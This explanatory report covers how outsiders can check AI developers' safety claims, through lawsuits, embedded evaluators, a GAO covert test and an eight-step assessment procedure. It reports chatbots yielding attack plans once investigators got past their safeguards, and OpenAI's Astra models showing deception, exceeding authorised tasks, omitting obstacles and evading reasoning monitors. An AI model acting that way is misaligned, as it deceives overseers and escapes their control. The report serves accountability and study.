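On the day the FTC sent its demands, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in state court. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that they accuse OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to be too agreeable and to imitate compassion so that people would trust it and use it longer. They also allege that the chatbot has reinforced delusions, given dangerous medical advice and sometimes encouraged users to harm themselves or others.

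The states allege that OpenAI broke their consumer protection laws by misleading consumers about all this. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said that the company "claims ChatGPT is safe while it's giving dangerous medical advice", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), from the newsletter Platformer. The states want penalties, damages and changes to the product. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models until OpenAI can show that those models share human values.

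OpenAI replied that it has protections for younger users that many rivals lack, such as parental controls and reminders to take breaks, and that "no system can be perfect". The reply does not address whether the company's earlier safety claims were accurate. To win on deception, the states will have to identify those claims and show that they were likely to mislead people. They generally don't have to prove that each customer saw and relied on a claim, so they should avoid the obstacle that stopped Tesla's buyers from suing as a group.

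Platformer reports that all the attorneys general except Arizona's are Republicans. It adds that 42 attorneys general took part in a similar action against Meta in 2023 and that the same approach has won $942 million from the company. Florida had sued OpenAI in June.

| Action | What someone alleges or is investigating | What a court or agency has decided |
|---|---|---|
| Midas Project, September 2026 | OpenAI broke its own framework, and so SB 53 | Nothing; only the attorney general can bring a case |
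| FTC inquiry | Possible consumer protection violations by OpenAI, Anthropic and others | Nothing; the agency has made no public accusation |
| Eight states' suits, October 2026 | OpenAI misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety | Nothing; the cases have only begun |

### Truer claims or vaguer ones

A penalty should make false claims rarer if it is large and likely enough. Suppose a misleading claim would earn a developer $50 million, and a regulator has a one-in-ten chance of catching it and imposing the maximum fine. Under SB 53, the maximum is $1 million per violation, so the expected fine is $100,000, too little to offset the gain. For an EU fine of $2 billion, the expected fine is $200 million. Damage to the company's reputation would add to both figures, and for SB 53 it probably matters more than the fine.

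Developers can avoid penalties more easily by making vague commitments than by keeping specific ones. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune that under SB 53 it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are", so long as the companies then follow them. OpenAI chose specific rules, with four categories and three tiers, and outsiders could see within months that the tiers were missing. If it had promised only to consider relevant risks, the Midas Project would have had nothing to check. Anthropic had already put its stronger promises in a voluntary policy outside its legal framework, and xAI had replaced a numerical limit with a general rule. Both companies may have had other motives, but a lawyer trying to reduce their legal risk would have recommended the same changes.

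Anthropic's prospectus, by contrast, contains specific admissions about weapons, broken safeguards and models that entered real systems, along with many pages of "may" and "could". Securities law punishes omissions as well as falsehoods, so the company could not protect itself just by being vague. The sentences in the past tense are the most informative, because they describe things that happened and investors could sue if they were false.

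Developers can also face liability for candid warnings. On 12 November, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, seeking to block their development of AI models. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026) reports that the groups accuse the companies of knowingly creating a catastrophic risk, and cite the executives' warnings. Seventeen days before the suit, Anthropic had told investors that its warnings might be used in this way. If the suit succeeds, executives will have a strong reason to stop warning the public, while the states' suits against OpenAI discourage public reassurances.

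Developers can't stay silent, because SB 53 requires them to publish a framework and a report on each new model. A duty to publish specific information is easier to enforce than a ban on misleading statements, because anyone can see that a document is missing, but proving that a sentence misled people may take years. However, SB 53 lets each company decide much of the detail. If the state specified which test results a report must contain, a developer could no longer avoid liability by promising less.

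## Outside tests and a procedure for assessing a claim

Even when a law requires a developer to report on its models, the developer runs most of the tests and writes the report. Outsiders can check its claims by testing the products on sale, or by asking for the access its own researchers have. Such access used to depend almost entirely on the developer's goodwill. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside assessors had received early versions of its o3 model. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from OpenAI's contracts with such testers, who needed the company's written approval before publishing work on unreleased models. OpenAI said payment never depended on the results, and it let some testers use models without safeguards. But a reader who saw a favourable outside result could not know whether the company had refused to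 approve an unfavourable one.

### METR's staff inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to Anthropic. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had started work. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), describes the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk staff. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

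Those cuts can be large. On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR reports that it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers cannot check the redacted evidence themselves, so they have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

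METR has disagreed with Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) judged that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI that automates AI research. Anthropic had relied on a survey about how people used its models, and METR thought the survey's sample size, questions and framing made it weak evidence about the overall risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers a later report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

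Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit, and that METR has too few staff and only the authority Anthropic chooses to give it. METR's criticisms are evidence that it doesn't approve whatever Anthropic writes, but they don't show what would happen if its findings threatened a major launch. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners regulators place in large banks, but a bank cannot withdraw its examiner's legal powers.

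### OpenAI's four assessors

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Sam Altman promised on 12 September to match Anthropic's offer. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

Each has a narrower task than METR has at Anthropic. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for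 more than $5 billion.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is the most detailed about the assessment's limits. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff will review OpenAI's alignment tests and use a handful of models, at least one of them internal. OpenAI must approve the staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and will report which requests OpenAI declined. It cannot publish results about internal-only models, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

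Transluce also states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that AI safety researchers think the programme falls far short of what OpenAI promised. They are right about access so far, though Transluce expects a broader assessment in early 2027. The terms are still better than those in OpenAI's 2025 contracts. OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo Research can explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

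### Government centres and the GAO's covert tests

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, and the UK's AI Security Institute also test models before release. They don't rely on developers for funding, but they need developers' cooperation when testing is voluntary. How much they disclose varies. The British institute published its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, while the public knows CAISI's opinion of Fable 5's safeguards only through Anthropic.

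In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies. It published the results in *Artificial Intelligence* on 18 November 2026. Investigators asked two of the chatbots for help with an attack using explosives and the other two for help attacking the electricity grid. All four produced plans, each in under 12 hours, and GAO judged the plans feasible after research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

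In every case, the safeguards refused a request, removed information or suspended an account, but the investigators got past them with common techniques. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) explains that GAO assigned the services to the two scenarios at random and identified them by letter instead of name in the results.

Readers can't rank the companies because GAO identifies them only by letter, but the general finding applies to all four. If a company had said that spring that common jailbreaks could not get attack plans out of its chatbot, GAO's tests would contradict it. They would not contradict a claim that the chatbot was safe for people who don't try to defeat its safeguards. The tests also did not cover Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June.

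GAO's result also depends on the baseline. GAO found that the chatbots could combine existing information into a workable plan within hours instead of weeks or months. A developer could therefore truthfully say that its chatbot had revealed no secrets, even though the chatbot could save an attacker weeks of work.

Among these arrangements, the testers who can see the most also depend most on the developer's consent.

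| Testers | What they can see | Dependence on the developer | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what the company's risk staff see | Anthropic grants the access | Findings, with cuts in agreed categories |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Selected models, tests and records | OpenAI agrees the scope of each assessment | Findings, subject to redaction; for Transluce, only on released models |
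| CAISI and the AI Security Institute | Some models before release | Often need cooperation, but not money | Some results; others stay private |
| GAO | What any user sees | None during the covert tests | Results without company names attached |

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees may be the only people who can tell that a published claim does not match the company's test results. In October 2026, a public dispute arose over whether they can safely correct such a claim, after OpenAI fired three members of its safety team.

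Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not disclose what each person had done.

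The researchers give different reasons for their firing. Korbak said OpenAI told him, orally and not in writing, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and that its IT staff had not removed it when she asked. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety above its short-term interests. In a joint letter, the three denied leaking concerns to the press about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model.

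Parts of both accounts could be true, though both sides have reputations to protect. Korbak might have broken a confidentiality rule while doing his job, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who cause it trouble. To judge the motive, an outsider would need the rules, a record of what each person shared or opened, and examples of how OpenAI treated other staff who did the same.

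Whatever the motive, a cautious employee might now say less to an outside assessor, even about permitted subjects, because OpenAI has not explained which conduct crossed the line. Apollo Research already cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. An assessor should therefore not treat silence from OpenAI's staff as agreement with the company's claims.

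METR did publish a detailed report on the Hugging Face incident in late August. The dismissed researchers feared that OpenAI would use their case to end or restrict its work with METR. In November, OpenAI engaged METR again, with a limited scope.

### What a rival can check

Rival developers have the skill to test each other's models and a reason to look for faults. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared the results with those of four of its own models. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models for the tests, so the results reflect the underlying models more than the services customers used.

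The tests could confirm or challenge claims about how models behave. The Claude models did well at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for problems such as flattery, self-preservation and support for misuse. Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that o3 was the most robust in these tests, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini helped with misuse more readily. OpenAI said the findings generally matched its own research priorities, so outsiders had some confirmation from a competitor of problems OpenAI was already working on.

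Competing developers can use the same test result to promote their own models. On questions designed to elicit made-up answers, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined less often but gave more false answers. Anthropic could have called its models cautious, and OpenAI could have called its own more useful.

OpenAI warned against strict comparisons between models. In one set of tests, it took attack prompts that people had developed against particular models and ran them on others. A model that resists prompts written to defeat a competitor may still have weaknesses that nobody has looked for. OpenAI also found that errors by its automatic grader had made the Claude models look worse than they were in one jailbreak test.

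A rival that sees only public models cannot check claims about training, unreleased models or internal use. Its access can also end suddenly. Briefly reports that Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's special access shortly afterwards, following a dispute over terms of use.

### The procedure

Few people assessing a claim will have METR's access or GAO's investigators. They can still do most of the following with public documents.

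1. **Find the original wording.** Use the transcript, filing or system card instead of a headline, and save a copy, because developers sometimes replace a file without changing its address.
2. **Fill in the seven parts.** Write down the object, hazard, baseline, conditions, strength, date and evidence, and speaker. Where the speaker left one out, write "not stated" instead of guessing.
3. **Look for statements to other audiences in the same period.** Choose the period before searching, such as three months either side, and keep the statements that agree as well as those that seem to conflict.
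4. **Apply the matching test.** Mark every part that differs and ask whether the difference could make both statements true.
5. **Date the claim against both test results and regulatory events.** Put the claim, the tests, the model releases and the official acts on one timeline. A claim that changed before anyone expected an official act needs another explanation.
6. **Ask what the speaker gains and what a false claim would cost.** The answer shows how much checking the claim needs. It cannot show whether the claim is true.
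7. **Look for outside evidence.** Check that the testers examined the same object under the same conditions, who gave them access, and whether anyone could stop them publishing.
8. **Grade the result.** Choose one of the five grades below and name the evidence that would change it.

| Grade | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicted | Reliable evidence, or a matching statement known to be true, shows that the claim is false | The name "Full Self-Driving", according to the judge in Tesla's case |
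| Misleading | The wording is defensible, but the speaker left out or blurred a fact that would change the listener's judgement | Anthropic's 12 June statement, which omitted British testers' progress against Fable 5's safeguards |
| Unsupported | The speaker's evidence is available and does not justify the claim | Part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in METR's view |
| Supported | Evidence that outsiders can examine bears out the claim as worded | The jump in Mythos Preview's ability to exploit software flaws |
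| Undecidable | A missing part, or evidence outsiders cannot see, could change the answer | Whether Anthropic's safeguards improved enough between 2 and 9 June |

"Unsupported" and "undecidable" are easy to confuse. An assessor who reads the developer's argument and finds it weak should call the claim unsupported. If the argument depends on a confidential test, the claim is undecidable until someone trustworthy sees the test.

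The results of outside testing need careful interpretation even when testers find nothing. If they try 100 jailbreaks and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be about 3%. At that rate, there is roughly a 5% chance that all 100 would fail (0.97¹⁰⁰).

### Errors the procedure guards against

A change in a claim can be honest, though critics often treat every change as dishonest. In the timeline from step 5, the developer can point to a new model or test that explains the change, as Anthropic could in 2025 when it stopped ruling out that its model could help with weapons. A change deserves more suspicion if the evidence the company cites came after it.

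The opposite error is to treat consistency as proof of truth. A company that gives regulators, customers and investors the same false account will pass the matching test. NASA's managers could have sincerely told every audience that the space shuttle's seals were an acceptable risk, and still been wrong. Only the outside testing in step 7 can catch such an error, so even a developer with a perfectly consistent record needs it.

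Motives come late, in step 6, because judging them early can distort how an assessor reads everything else. An assessor who has already decided that a company wants to look safe starts to read ordinary qualifications as evasions. The same caution applies to critics, who may be rivals, former employees or campaigners, and their claims should go through the same eight steps.

An assessor will not be able to settle some claims, and should not count these against the company. A developer may have a good reason to withhold a test of a weapons capability, for example. It should not get credit for a test it withholds, but the assessor can ask whether it has let anyone independent see the results.

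### OpenAI's Astra models, autumn 2026

On 28 September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. In mid-November OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

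In its launch post, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI reported that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra, its September model, on most alignment tests. The new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, but extra instructions in OpenAI's coding agent greatly reduced the problem.

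| Part | GPT-6.1 Astra, September | GPT-6.2 Astra, November |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A model OpenAI had not released | The new model; extra instructions in the coding agent reduce one problem |
| Hazard | Deception and exceeding authorised tasks | Improper actions and unreported obstacles, among others |
| Baseline | OpenAI's own standards | GPT-6 Astra |
| Conditions | Internal alignment tests | Alignment tests, including simulated workplace tasks |
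| Strength | Fell short | About the same on most tests, better on some, worse on two |
| Date and evidence | Late September, after the tests | Mid-November, with a system card |
| Speaker | Saachi Jain, with further details from the Journal | OpenAI |

GPT-6.2 matched an earlier model, while GPT-6.1 missed a standard. The two claims concern different models and baselines, so they don't contradict each other, but they also can't be compared directly. To tell whether OpenAI had fixed the problem or relaxed the standard, an outsider would need the pass mark and GPT-6.1's scores on the same tests. Developers publish system cards for models they release, so a shelved model can easily have none.

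In September, OpenAI's chief scientist warned that alignment and monitoring remained unsolved. The November post is also compatible with that warning, because a model can match its predecessor on alignment tests while both models fall short of what the scientist meant.

The timeline cannot isolate the effect of regulation. The Midas Project's complaint came in September, and the FTC's demands and the eight states' lawsuits followed in October. OpenAI was also dealing with the aftermath of the Hugging Face break-in and competing with Anthropic's new models. OpenAI decided to shelve GPT-6.1 before the October actions, but after some of the pressure had begun. It gave up an October launch, which makes its admission about GPT-6.1 more credible than a reassurance would have been, although a company facing criticism may also benefit from looking cautious.

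OpenAI's own published figures support its statement about GPT-6.2's scores. The company reported worse results along with better ones, so the launch post is not a clear case of selective emphasis.

There is no way to tell whether GPT-6.2 is as well behaved as GPT-6 in ordinary use. In the system card, which Mowshowitz quotes in a separate review, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

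Two models can have the same overall score even if one misbehaves more often in tests it doesn't recognise. Suppose a hypothetical model misbehaves in 1% of the tests it recognises and 10% of those it doesn't. If it recognises a fifth of the tests, its overall score is 8.2%. Suppose its successor recognises three-fifths of the tests, misbehaves in 1% of those, and also scores 8.2%. It must then misbehave in 19% of the tests it doesn't recognise, almost twice its predecessor's rate. Awareness may have affected GPT-6.2's behaviour much less than this, or not at all, but equal scores are not enough to tell.

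Fortune, describing a complaint by the Midas Project, reported that OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyberattacks. This is a journalist's paraphrase, so under step 1 the assessor should look for the exact sentence in OpenAI's system card for the model. A developer may give a model the highest rating because it found a dangerous ability, or as a precaution because it could not rule one out. Without the exact sentence, a critic can cite Fortune for the rating but should not use it to show that OpenAI contradicted itself.

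Outside evidence on GPT-6.2 may be available within months. Apollo Research is examining whether OpenAI's monitors would detect the reasoning behind an attempt to undermine its controls. Transluce is checking how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, and it may publish its findings about released models. Their reports may omit GPT-6.1's scores or the standard it missed, because OpenAI can ask them to remove anything that is not already public.
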